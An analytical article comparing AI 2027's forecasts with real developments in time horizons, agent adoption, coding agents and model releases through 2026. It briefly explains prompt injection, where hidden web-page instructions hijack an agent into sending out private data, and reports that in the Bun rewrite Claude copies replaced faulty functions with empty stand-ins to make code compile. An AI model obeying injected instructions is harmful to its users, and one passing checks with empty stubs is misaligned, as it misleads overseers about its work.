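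The lower grade is the fairer test of what AI 2027 told its readers, since the drawn curve is the one they saw. Its authors produced the central run for comparison only after titotal's criticism, but that run comes from the original model, so they did not invent an easier target. The AI Futures Project said its newer model would have earned a grade between the two if it had existed in April 2025.

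The 1.04 is also weak support for the scenario, because AI progress could match the central run in 2025 without any sign of the very rapid growth that run requires in 2026. Both curves lead to a superhuman coder in early 2027, but the central run is lower at the end of 2025, so it has to rise faster afterwards.

### The target for the end of 2026

The central run reaches about 120 hours by the end of 2026. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a regularly updated list of results, gives 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. To get from there to 120 hours between April and December, the horizon would have to double more than five times, or about once every seven weeks.

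Nothing published suggests growth that fast. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that METR's November update found a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months. At that rate, the 80% horizon would grow from Claude Mythos Preview's level to about 17 hours by the end of 2026 and 120 hours around November 2027, which would put this part of the scenario almost a year late.

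METR published the update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. According to Faisal, who cites The Information, recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. METR's headline figures are usually 50% horizons. If this is one of them, and the ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons is the same as it was for GPT-5, the 80% horizon is about 7 hours. Even if the working week were the 80% horizon, it would be only a third of the 120 hours.

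Horizons this long are also hard to measure. In May, METR warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. To find the length at which a model starts to fail, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model fails. METR's *February 2026 progress report* notes that the tasks behind its original estimates mostly took people 8 hours or less. A model that solves nearly all of them would get much the same results whether its true horizon was 20 hours or 100.

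METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 shows how large this uncertainty can be. The 50% horizon was about 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours, according to *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). An 80% horizon of about 3 hours is more reliable because many of METR's tasks are around that length, but it is still uncertain because it depends on the slope of the whole curve.

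The November update added tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The longer tasks let METR measure stronger models, although estimating how long people would take provides weaker evidence than timing them.

It is also unclear how long a horizon AI 2027's story requires. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, by Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, still called METR's trend the best single piece of evidence for forecasting when AI will automate coding. By then, Kokotajlo had cut his estimate of the 80% horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one. By August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* said it was unclear whether any finite horizon would correspond to an automated coder, and favored extrapolating coding uplift instead.

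### Time horizons on real work

METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs. According to METR's own account, quoted in Witkin's *Against the METR graph*, a program can score every task automatically, and no task involves working with or against other agents. Few tasks require careful use of a limited resource, and very few penalise mistakes heavily. METR's November update included some work that calls for more judgement, and the models did worse on it. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and that its staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

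In *The Real World vs the Graphs* (November 2026), the writer Ramez Naam goes further, putting AI's 80% horizon on real research work at about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He bases these estimates on the companies' own data. In September 2026, OpenAI published how often AI succeeded at tasks of different lengths inside the company each month from January to July. It extended the data in November and changed its method. Google DeepMind released a similar chart with its Gemini Argon model, but for one period only.

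Naam's figure of 16 minutes is longer than the horizon in OpenAI's reported results because Naam adjusted for failures that may not be the AI's fault. A researcher may have asked for something ambiguous or impossible, or a tool the AI relied on may have broken.

Suppose, for example, that one task in ten is impossible. An AI that completes 72% of all tasks then completes 80% of the possible ones, so its corrected 80% horizon is the task length at which its raw success rate is 72%. On a curve like GPT-5's, that length is about 1.7 times the uncorrected horizon. If one task in five were impossible, the raw success rate could never rise above 80%, and even a perfect AI would seem to have almost no 80% horizon. Any such figure for real work therefore depends heavily on how many failures have other causes. Naam says this uncertainty barely changes his conclusions.

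The gaps Naam reports are larger than a factor of 1.7. To estimate what benchmarks imply for the newest models, he uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Among the models METR has measured, the 80% horizon doubles with about every five additional points on the index. The resulting estimates are roughly 9 hours for OpenAI, which is 33 times its real-work horizon, and 6 hours for Google, which is 41 times its real-work horizon. He estimates that AI 2027's original curve is more than 100 times too high.

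The best reply to Naam is that the two kinds of hours are different units. METR's hours are the time a generally skilled programmer needs, while a specialist who knows the field and the code could be up to ten times faster. If companies measure tasks by how long their own experts would take, a horizon of 9 hours on METR's scale could be less than one hour on theirs. Naam acknowledges this and credits AI 2027 with warning of the difference. Applying the full factor of ten shrinks his 33-fold and 41-fold gaps to about threefold and fourfold. The forecast for the end of 2026 would still be too high, because its 120 METR hours become 12 expert hours, which is 45 times Naam's figure for OpenAI.

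A difference in units also can't explain a difference in growth, because multiplying every horizon by a constant leaves the doubling time unchanged. Naam argues that OpenAI's 80% horizon on real work grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than either METR's trend or AI 2027 implies. This is his most important point, but it is based on four months at one company. Researchers may also give their AI harder or vaguer tasks as it improves, which would hide some of the progress. There is evidence of faster improvement elsewhere, such as METR's estimate that Anthropic's capability index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, but it doesn't refute him, because that index also comes from benchmarks.

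Epoch AI tested six models, including the newest, on real tasks from its own work (Hong 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two models with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

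## Were the agents of 2025 as unreliable and little used as predicted?

General-purpose agents failed to catch on in 2025, as AI 2027 predicted. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent reportedly had 4 million weekly users around its launch in July and lost more than three quarters of them within months. It also failed at many office tasks in OpenAI's own tests. But several of the scenario's statements about agents were already true when the scenario was published, so they deserve little credit as forecasts.

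### What was already true in April 2025

OpenAI released its agent Operator on 23 January 2025, ten weeks before AI 2027 was published. Operator used its own web browser, looking at screenshots of pages and then clicking, scrolling and typing. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025), it could fill in forms and order groceries, and the company's partners included DoorDash, the delivery service in AI 2027's burrito example. OpenAI designed Operator to ask for approval before submitting an order. Platformer's *OpenAI launches its agent* reported that only subscribers to the $200-a-month ChatGPT Pro plan could use it.

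| Claim for mid-2025 | Situation before AI 2027 came out |
|---|---|
| The world gets its first glimpse of agents | Operator had been available since January |
| Agents run errands such as ordering food | Operator ordered groceries |
| Agents ask before buying | Operator was supposed to do so |
| The best performance costs hundreds of dollars a month | ChatGPT Pro cost $200 and the coding agent Devin $500 |
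| Agents are unreliable in practice | OpenAI admitted this of Operator, but its successors might have been better |
| Agents better than Operator still struggle to win wide use | Unknown |
| Many companies fit agents into their work | Unknown |

AI 2027 acknowledges in a footnote that the $200 and $500 prices were current, and its main text calls Operator an earlier version of the agents it describes. The first four rows therefore predict only that little would change for a few months.

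AI 2027's forecast about usage was bolder. It predicted that better agents would soon arrive but that most people would still not use them. By contrast, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote around the start of 2025 that he expected that year's agents to join the workforce and "materially change the output of companies".

In its February 2026 grading, the AI Futures Project judged the paragraph on personal assistants correct and the one on reliability and price "broadly accurate". It cited an animation in which ChatGPT agent books a trip on Expedia, but gave no usage figures or test results. It had conceded that companies' rules for their models were easy to predict, but it did not concede the same about the price of agents or their requests for confirmation. Its grades fairly describe 2025 but overstate how much the authors foresaw.

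### What OpenAI launched in July

ChatGPT agent came out on 17 July 2025 and replaced Operator. It combined Operator's ability to use websites with the research abilities of an earlier OpenAI tool, and it could also run code and edit files on a virtual computer. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) gives examples of tasks a personal assistant might do, though it does not use that phrase. The agent could look at a user's calendar and prepare a briefing on upcoming client meetings, or plan a Japanese breakfast for four and buy the ingredients.

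The agent asked for permission before it bought anything, required the user to watch while it sent emails, and refused to make bank transfers. AI 2027 had attributed such checks to people's reluctance to let an agent spend their money unsupervised. OpenAI also wanted to protect users from prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page to hijack an agent that reads it. A hijacked agent could, for example, send the user's private data to an attacker. A request for confirmation gives the user a chance to stop it.

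### How many people used it

The most detailed usage figures come from The Information's *What Went Wrong With OpenAI's Year of Agents?*, which attributes them to one unnamed person with knowledge of the product. At its peak, ChatGPT agent had 4 million weekly users, all paying subscribers. That was about 11% of the 35 million subscribers who used ChatGPT each week, but only 0.6% of all 680 million weekly users. A few months later, the agent had fewer than 1 million weekly users.

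OpenAI hoped that 10% of ChatGPT's weekly users would use its agent. If that meant all users, the goal was 68 million people, and the agent never came close to it. If it meant only subscribers, the agent met the goal at launch but then fell well below it. OpenAI also halved its forecast of 2025 revenue from agents, to $1.4 billion.

AI 2027 correctly predicted low usage but may have missed the main reason for it. The scenario describes agents that are unreliable and expensive, while The Information's source said that people did not quite know what to do with a general-purpose agent that used a browser. The Decoder's *ChatGPT Agent reportedly lost 75% of its users* adds that the agent had problems with speed, reliability and security. If confusion about its purpose was the main cause, a more reliable agent might not have been used much more.

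OpenAI and the AI search company Perplexity also launched web browsers with built-in agents in 2025. A columnist for the Observer (2026) writes that both browsers struggled to attract users, but gives no figures, so this is weak evidence.

More people used OpenAI's agents in 2026, when the company had different products. The Next Web (2026) reported in July that 10 million people a week used either Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, or ChatGPT Work, which acts across a person's apps and files. More than a million people used Codex for work outside software, more than the total reportedly using ChatGPT agent after its decline. These counts are OpenAI's own and unaudited, but they suggest that agents for general work began to be used more widely about a year after the period the scenario describes, partly through a tool built for programmers.

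### Shopping in ChatGPT

In September 2025, OpenAI tried a simpler way to sell things, called Instant Checkout. A user asked ChatGPT for a product, tapped "Buy" on one of the results, and confirmed the order, shipping and payment details (OpenAI, *Buy it in ChatGPT*, 2025). ChatGPT passed these to the merchant, which took the payment and delivered the goods. At launch, American users could buy single items from Etsy sellers.

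Walmart (2025) announced in October that its customers would be able to "simply chat and buy". From November, it offered about 200,000 products through ChatGPT's Instant Checkout, according to Search Engine Land. Axios' *Retailers split on AI checkout options amid mixed results* (2026) reports that, according to Walmart executive Daniel Danker, shoppers completed purchases inside ChatGPT at a third of the rate of those it sent to Walmart's website. Danker called the experience "unsatisfying". In January 2025, when he worked for the grocery delivery company Instacart, he had praised Operator in OpenAI's launch post for making groceries "incredibly easy" to order.

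In March 2026, OpenAI conceded in *Powering Product Discovery in ChatGPT* (2026) that the first version of Instant Checkout had not been flexible enough. It now let merchants use their own checkouts while it focused on helping people choose products. Several people involved told Modern Retail (2026) that the programme had not driven sales. Walmart put its own assistant, Sparky, inside ChatGPT, where customers could use their Walmart accounts. The clothing retailer Gap, by contrast, let people buy its products directly in Google's Gemini.

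Instant Checkout is a limited test of AI 2027's claims because it left every decision to the shopper and did little more than pass on an order. Danker's comparison may also be uneven, since people who click through to a shop's website may already be more likely to buy. Still, the result is relevant to a footnote in AI 2027, which predicts that people will at first want to supervise an agent's purchases and will get used to small automatic ones over the next few years. Walmart's customers held back even when they approved each purchase themselves. The prediction could still come true, but shoppers started out more reluctant than AI 2027 assumed.

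Sparky did better inside Walmart's own app. The Observer column reports that about half of the app's users had tried it, which suggests that many shoppers will try an AI assistant in a shop they already use. The column also reports that people who used Sparky placed orders that were 35% larger on average. That doesn't show that Sparky makes people spend more, because someone planning a big shop has more reason to ask for help.

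### How often agents failed

AI 2027's other example of an errand was adding up a month's expenses in a spreadsheet. OpenAI tested ChatGPT agent on SpreadsheetBench, a set of 912 spreadsheet-editing problems based on real situations. The agent scored 45.5% when it could edit the files directly and 35.3% when it couldn't. Microsoft's Copilot in Excel scored 20.0%, and humans scored 71.3%. The agent did better at changing particular cells (50.6%) than at changing whole sheets (37.5%). Adding up one column is probably easier than the average problem, but with scores this low, a user would still need to check the agent's work on a budget.

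ChatGPT agent did better at research. It scored 68.9% on BrowseComp, which tests whether an agent can find obscure information online. OpenAI also had experts compare its output on professional tasks, such as drawing up a loan repayment schedule, with the work of top performers in each field. The experts judged the agent's work at least as good in about half the cases. The other cases were not necessarily failures, because work can be worse than a top performer's and still be useful.

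OpenAI ran these tests itself and chose which results to publish, so they are more likely to overstate the agent's ability than to understate it. For SpreadsheetBench, it also used different spreadsheet software from the benchmark's creators, which it said might have changed the grades slightly. Even the best-scoring agent on OSWorld at the end of 2025 failed to complete more than a quarter of the benchmark's simple computer tasks.

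Long errands are especially hard because mistakes accumulate. If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time and can't correct its errors, it completes a 20-step errand only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). This calculation is too pessimistic, since real agents can notice and fix some of their mistakes. But it shows how an agent can look impressive in a short demonstration and still be unreliable in ordinary use.

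AI 2027 correctly predicted that agents would be unreliable, but the failures OpenAI acknowledged were much duller than the hilarious blunders the scenario described. Operator had trouble with slideshows and calendars. ChatGPT agent's slides could look rudimentary, and some changed when users exported them to PowerPoint.

### What the best agents cost

AI 2027's price claim became less accurate during 2025. Operator had required the $200 Pro plan, but OpenAI also included ChatGPT agent in the $20 Plus plan. Pro subscribers could send the agent 400 messages a month and Plus subscribers 40, so both paid 50 cents a message, ignoring everything else in the plans. The launch post mentions no better version for Pro subscribers, so the extra $180 mainly bought more use. People who relied on the agent every day still had to pay $200 a month or buy extra credits, but occasional users could get the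 same agent for $20.

### Agents in companies

AI 2027 also predicted that many companies would find ways to use agents despite their faults. The consulting firm McKinsey surveyed 1,993 people about their employers' use of AI between 25 June and 29 July 2025, almost exactly the period in question. McKinsey defined agents as systems that act in the real world, planning and carrying out several steps of a workflow.

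*The state of AI in 2025* (Singla, Sukharevsky et al., 2025) reported that 23% of respondents said their organisations were expanding their use of agents in at least one business function. Another 39% said their organisations had begun experimenting with them. In any single function, such as marketing or human resources, no more than 10% reported expanding their use. Agents were most common in IT, where they helped with service-desk requests, and in knowledge management, where they did research. The prediction therefore holds if experiments count as finding a use for agents, but it describes fewer than a quarter of the organisations if only wider deployment counts.

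Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,719 people in May and June 2026 for *The state of AI in 2026*. Among respondents from organisations with annual revenue above $1 billion, 40% reported scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share at smaller organisations stayed at 22%. The 40% figure is based on 595 people and has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the increase.

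The 40% also includes agents used in software engineering, so the share for office agents alone may be lower. Of the respondents who used AI in their own jobs, 72% were executives or senior managers, who may know that their company has deployed agents but not how well they work. Only 37% of respondents said AI had contributed anything to their organisation's operating profit, about the same as in 2025.

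The US Census Bureau asks firms whether they use AI at all, which is a broader question than whether they use agents. In July 2026, 22% of American firms used AI, while nearly nine in ten of McKinsey's respondents said that their organisations used it regularly. (McKinsey's own 22% is the share of smaller organisations that were scaling agents.) The main reason for the gap is probably company size. More than a third of McKinsey's respondents worked for organisations with over $1 billion in revenue, while most American firms are small. A firm that uses agents also uses AI, so by the Census count at least 78% of American firms were not using agents a year after the scenario's "mid-2025".

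## Did coding agents come to work like employees?

Coding agents began working like employees about half a year later than AI 2027 predicted, and then did bigger jobs than it had suggested. By spring 2026, AI wrote most of the code at some software companies. People still had to set up the work, deal with the AI's stranger mistakes and decide when to release the result.

AI 2027 says that the coding AIs of 2025 "function more like employees" and take instructions through Slack or Microsoft Teams. It compares the Agent-1 of early 2026 to a scatterbrained employee. Kokotajlo and colleagues reason that a day's work can usually be split into smaller tasks, so a model that is bad at long tasks can still do much of a person's job if someone splits up the work.

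In a footnote to its 2025 claim, AI 2027 predicted that coding agents would move towards working like Devin, which was already on sale. It was therefore predicting that an existing way of working would improve and spread.

### How a coding agent works

A coding agent is a language model combined with software that lets it act on a computer. The developer describes a task, and the agent finds the relevant files in the project, edits them and runs the tests. If a test fails, the agent reads the error message, changes the code and runs the tests again, until they pass or it gives up. With an ordinary chatbot, the developer had to do these steps by hand, copying code out of the chat and pasting errors back in.

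*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) classifies agents by how closely a person supervises them. A developer watches a synchronous agent while it works and approves its changes. An asynchronous agent takes a whole task and works alone on a remote computer. GitHub, a website where developers store and discuss code, launched an asynchronous agent on 19 May 2025. Developers assign it a task the same way they would assign one to a colleague. It returns a pull request, a set of proposed changes that a person can inspect, send back or merge into the main code. This way of working is very close to that of the employee-like agent in AI 2027, except that the instructions arrive through the project's task list instead of Slack.

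### From early agents to Claude Opus 4.5

Anthropic released an early version of its agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, two months before AI 2027 came out. In summer 2025, agents could sometimes do a day's work. According to the curve METR fitted to its results, GPT-5 had roughly a one-in-four chance of completing a task that takes a person eight hours, and a one-in-six chance for a 16-hour task. If everyday programming resembles METR's tasks, the scenario's phrase "sometimes saving hours or even days" was fair.

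However, agents were less common than the scenario's wording suggests. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) looked for traces of agents in 128,018 GitHub projects and estimated that 22% to 29% had adopted them. That is fast adoption for tools only a few months old, but most projects had not adopted them. A follow-up in June, *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (2026), found that agents were "already ubiquitous" in its sample and had built many projects almost entirely. It covered only new projects, so the two results can't be used to calculate a growth rate.

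Many users date the big change to Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) notes that independent evaluations and programmers' reviews treated it and its successor, Opus 4.6, as a leap in what agents could do. At the software company in the study, the share of pull requests labelled as AI's work rose from almost nothing before June 2025 to about 90% in April 2026, with the fastest rise after Opus 4.5 came out.

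Showing that the model caused the change is harder. He and colleagues tested whether developers' output had jumped after each new model. As a check, they tested August 2025, when none of the models in their analysis came out, and found an equally large jump. Developers were using AI more every month, which would raise output with or without a better model. But Demirer and colleagues, who had data on far more developers, found that the effects followed the timing of major model launches. Better models probably mattered, then, but the evidence for a sudden leap is still mostly users' impressions.

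### Revenue and the share of code written by AI

Claude Code's annualized revenue passed $500 million by early September 2025, after usage had grown more than tenfold in three months. The AI Futures Project cited this when it graded the 2025 claim "fairly accurate". In early 2026, Anthropic put Claude Code's annualized revenue at over $2.5 billion.

The revenue shows that companies wanted the tool, but it is a poor measure of how much work the tool did. At the company in He and colleagues' study, spending on Claude Code rose about 20-fold, from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, while pull requests per developer rose only 1.7-fold.

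Companies also report how much of their code AI writes. Google said in 2026 that AI wrote 75% of its new code. At Anthropic, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged in May 2026, up from a few percent before Claude Code, according to HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor*. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic concedes that counting lines almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

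AI can write 80% of the code without saving 80% of the labour. Suppose an engineer still writes 100 lines a day, and an agent adds 400 lines that nobody would otherwise have written. AI's share is 80%, but the engineer has saved no time. Writing code is also only part of the job. If it takes a quarter of her week and AI takes over 80% of it, she saves at most a fifth of the week, less the time she spends checking the agent's code.

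### A company that doubled its output

A study by He and colleagues shows that the two measures can differ widely. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their output within a year by using AI, and chose merged pull requests per engineer as the measure. The researchers, who were independent of the company, obtained its records for 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

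The average active developer wrote 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. By the company's own measure, the increase was 2.31-fold. By then AI was writing about 90% of the pull requests. If AI had removed 90% of the labour, the same people could have produced ten times as much.

AI accounted for only part of the doubling. To estimate how much, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, and subtracted the change among colleagues whose use had not changed. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started and then grew with use, reaching 1.46 times the old level at April 2026 levels of use. Two other statistical methods gave smaller and less certain estimates of the effect of adoption. The researchers think these methods mistake some of AI's effect for the general trend, but the true size of the effect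 remains uncertain.

Engineers apparently did not split their work into smaller pieces to meet the target, since the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. The share of changes that developers later had to undo did not rise, although this measure would miss slower damage, such as code that becomes hard to maintain.

Other companies would probably gain less, because this one put no limit on spending for AI tools and had many new projects. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in repositories started since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, and the 12% was not statistically significant. The smaller gain in older repositories is consistent with METR's 2025 trial, in which experienced developers working on mature projects were slower with AI.

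### Much more code, a little more software

Demirer and colleagues tracked work past the pull request stage toward finished products, using GitHub activity and Microsoft's records of AI use for more than 100,000 developers. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier, before most people had such tools.

With all types of AI tools combined, developers made 180% more commits (saved sets of related changes), worked on 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases. The figures for commits and releases aren't quite comparable, because only the commits include the work of asynchronous agents. Eastwood, in *AI boosts worker productivity*, a summary from the MIT Sloan School of Management, explains that these agents can't publish releases, so the researchers estimated no effect for them. Without asynchronous agents,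 commits rose 140%, still far more than releases.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the work that people still do after the code exists, such as reviewing it and preparing a release. In their model, if the supply of code grows by a factor of A and human effort stays the same, the output of the next stage grows by a factor of

[θAᵖ + (1 − θ)]^(1/p), where p = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

Here θ measures how strongly the next stage depends on the supply of code, and σ measures how easily more code can replace human effort. They estimate σ at 0.25, a low value that makes p equal to −3. If θ is 0.5, for example, doubling the supply of code raises the next stage's output by 21%, and even an unlimited supply raises it by only 26%.

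The model's assumption that AI's work is useless until a person has reviewed it is a strong one, since the company that He and colleagues studied merged many changes without human review. If companies can safely automate review as well, the limit will loosen. For now, the extra code doesn't seem to have brought many extra users. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps in most of the four app marketplaces they examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise. The study can't measure software that companies build for their own use, where the benefits may be larger.

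### Moving Bun to another language

The most impressive single job was the translation of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, from the language Zig to Rust. Zig programmers have to manage much of the computer's memory by hand, and mistakes in doing so kept causing crashes in Bun. Rust catches many of these mistakes automatically. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 to translate all 535,496 lines between 3 and 14 May 2026. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so he has an interest in presenting the work favourably.

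Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate each pattern in the Zig code into Rust, and Claude wrote up the conclusions as a guide. Other agents worked out and recorded how long the program had to keep each piece of data in memory. Sumner read both documents and then tried the method on three of the 1,448 files.

For the full translation he ran up to 64 copies of Claude at once. One copy translated a file, two others looked for errors in it, and another applied the corrections. The reviewers saw only the changes, not the translator's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong. This stage took about two days, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* None of the code worked yet. The agents then fixed about 16,000 compilation errors, and then the failing tests.

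Some of their mistakes were ones a scatterbrained employee might make. Within two minutes of starting, copies of Claude were running commands that interfered with one another's unsaved work. When Sumner asked for code that would compile, they replaced faulty functions with empty stand-ins. He rarely corrected the code by hand. For most of the 11 days, he read the agents' output for problems and had Claude change the procedure that produced them. At the end, he checked that the tests had run, tried the program himself and merged the new code, but he did not yet feel confident enough to release it.

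The job cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. It introduced 19 known faults, which the team has since fixed. Sumner reports that Claude Code has used the new Bun since 17 June. The programmer Simon Willison checked his own copy of Claude Code and found the version number of a Bun release that was not yet officially out, which he called convincing (Willison, 2026).

Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year to do the job by hand, but he says the team would never have done it that way, so AI did not save three years of work. The task also suited agents unusually well. Unlike someone building a new product, the agents had a finished program that showed exactly what theirs had to do. The work divided neatly into files, and the existing tests made more than a million checks.

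### Compared with an employee

An employee can pursue one goal for months. Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon was only about 12 hours, although Anthropic's best model in March 2024 managed just four minutes, according to the company's *When AI builds itself*. The Bun project was much longer, but it consisted of thousands of short tasks within a procedure that Sumner directed. AI 2027 predicted that people would get a day's work out of Agent-1 in the same way, though the Bun project was on a far larger scale.

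Agents need clearer instructions than a good employee does, because an agent may treat an empty function as a repair, which few employees would do. The instructions don't have to come from a programmer, though. Anthropic studied seven months of Claude Code sessions and found that people in every major occupation succeeded at coding tasks nearly as often as software engineers. Users chose their own tasks, so the engineers may have attempted harder ones. The study also found that the more a user knew about the subject of the task, the more work Claude did per instruction.

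Companies review their employees' code too, but agents produce so much that reviewers can't keep up. In He and colleagues' study, the load on each reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests that people reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%. By the end, AI reviewers covered 84% of pull requests. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a smaller difference across 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80% of the changes without traces of AI, and the share was typically 8 percentage points lower for changes with such traces. The gap disappeared when the study weighted the results by contributor, so a few very active people may account for it.

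Employees remember last week's mistakes, but an agent normally starts a new session with only what the model learned in training and what it can read, so developers leave it written instructions. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) counted about 1.1 million public files of such instructions named AGENTS.md on GitHub, and another 870,000 named CLAUDE.md. Sumner's translation guide served the same purpose for Bun. These files work well for rules that someone thinks to include, but employees also pick up much that nobody writes down.

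People remained responsible for the agents' work. Sumner decided to merge the new Bun, and his team had to answer for the 19 faults. An agent can explain or repair a mistake, but a company can't hold it accountable the way it can an employee. AI 2027 did not predict otherwise for 2026, since it compares the AI agent to a scatterbrained employee who still has a manager.

### Where the scenario was too bold and too cautious

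AI 2027 overestimated how quickly coding agents would change programming in 2025. It said they were beginning to transform the field by the middle of the year, but at He and colleagues' company AI was only starting to write pull requests then, and output did not come close to doubling until April 2026. The prediction that agents would take instructions through Slack or Teams was also poor. The AI Futures Project did not find especially heavy use of agents through either, and developers mostly gave instructions in their code editors, at the command line or on sites such as GitHub.

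The description of Agent-1 was much more accurate, and its date was about right. By early 2026, agents could do a great deal of programming for people who divided up the work and watched for silly mistakes. If anything, the scenario underestimated what people could achieve this way. The AI Futures Project thinks coding agents may have been slightly more reliable than it expected. One engineer used agents to replace half a million lines of working software in 11 days, and nothing in the description of Agent-1 suggests that this would soon be possible.

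## Which real models match Agent-0 and Agent-1?

No real model matches Agent-0 or Agent-1 in every respect, and the best match depends on the criterion. GPT-5 is closest to Agent-0 in release date, but probably not in training compute. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both released in February 2026, fit the description of Agent-1 fairly well. Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, resembled Agent-2 in hacking ability, but in few other ways that outsiders can check.

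### What defines the fictional models

| | Agent-0 | Agent-1 | Agent-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 10²⁷ FLOP | 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
| Training finished | By late 2025 | Late 2025, with updates afterwards | Never, since its weights change every day |
| Released | By late 2025 | Early 2026 | Still internal in May 2027 |
| Skills | Not described | Great at helping with AI research, very fast at well-specified coding | Almost as good as the top human experts at research engineering |
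| Weaknesses | Not described | Bad at simple long tasks, such as beating an unfamiliar video game | Chooses research directions only as well as a 25th-percentile OpenBrain scientist |
| Speed of algorithmic progress | Not given | 1.5 times normal, later 2 times | 3 times normal |
| Hacking | Not described | Good | A little worse than the best humans, but thousands of copies can work at once |
| Biology | Not described | Could substantially help a terrorist design a bioweapon | Not described |

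AI 2027 gives only a date and a training run for Agent-0, so any comparison of its skill with real models must be indirect. Agent-0 is presumably at least as good as the scenario's mid-2025 agents, which score 65% on OSWorld and 85% on SWE-bench Verified.

Each fictional model in AI 2027 stands for several real ones. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote in a footnote that they expected OpenBrain to release models more often than every eight months, and that they left out the smaller releases for brevity. Real companies did release models much more often. A leaderboard from the software company Quesma includes seven models that OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and China's Z.ai released between 12 November and 22 December 2025, including three from OpenAI.

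### The real candidates

| Real model | Released | Closest match | In favour | Against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | Agent-0, by compute | Probably no leading company ran a much larger training run that year | Older than the scenario |
| o3 | April 2025 | Agent-0, loosely | Could reason at length and use tools | Half a year too early |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Agent-0, by date | OpenAI's main public model in autumn 2025 | Probably no large increase in compute |
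| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | Agent-0, by skill | 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified | Still below 85% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | Agent-1, by date and coding | 50% time horizon of about 12 hours | About 73% on OSWorld instead of 80% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 February 2026 | Agent-1, by date and hacking | OpenAI rated its hacking ability "High" | 64.7% on OSWorld |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026, to selected organisations | Agent-1 by benchmarks, Agent-2 by hacking | 79.6% on OSWorld, 100% on Cybench | No evidence of Agent-2's effect on research |
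| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | Stronger than Agent-1 at long games | Beat six first-time human players at a management game | Public, unlike Agent-2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Stronger than Agent-1 at unfamiliar games | 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 | Public, unlike Agent-2 |

Judged by training compute, either a model matching Agent-0 already existed when AI 2027 came out, or none existed by the end of 2025. In February 2026, the AI Futures Project's best guess was that no leading company had done a substantially larger training run than GPT-4.5's, though it stressed how uncertain this was. Outside estimates for xAI's Grok 4 range from 4 × 10²⁶ to 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP, or from well below Agent-0 to above Agent-1. The project also thought that GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 were probably continuations of the same base model, the network produced by the first and most general stage of training. If so,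 GPT-5 improved mostly through later training, not through the kind of large new run that defines Agent-0.

Real models matched Agent-0's skill around the end of 2025. But *Checking in on AI-2027*, an online review written that autumn, found that the scenario's predictions for August had essentially come true by the end of September. That was wrong for SWE-bench Verified, where no model reached the forecast score until April 2026.

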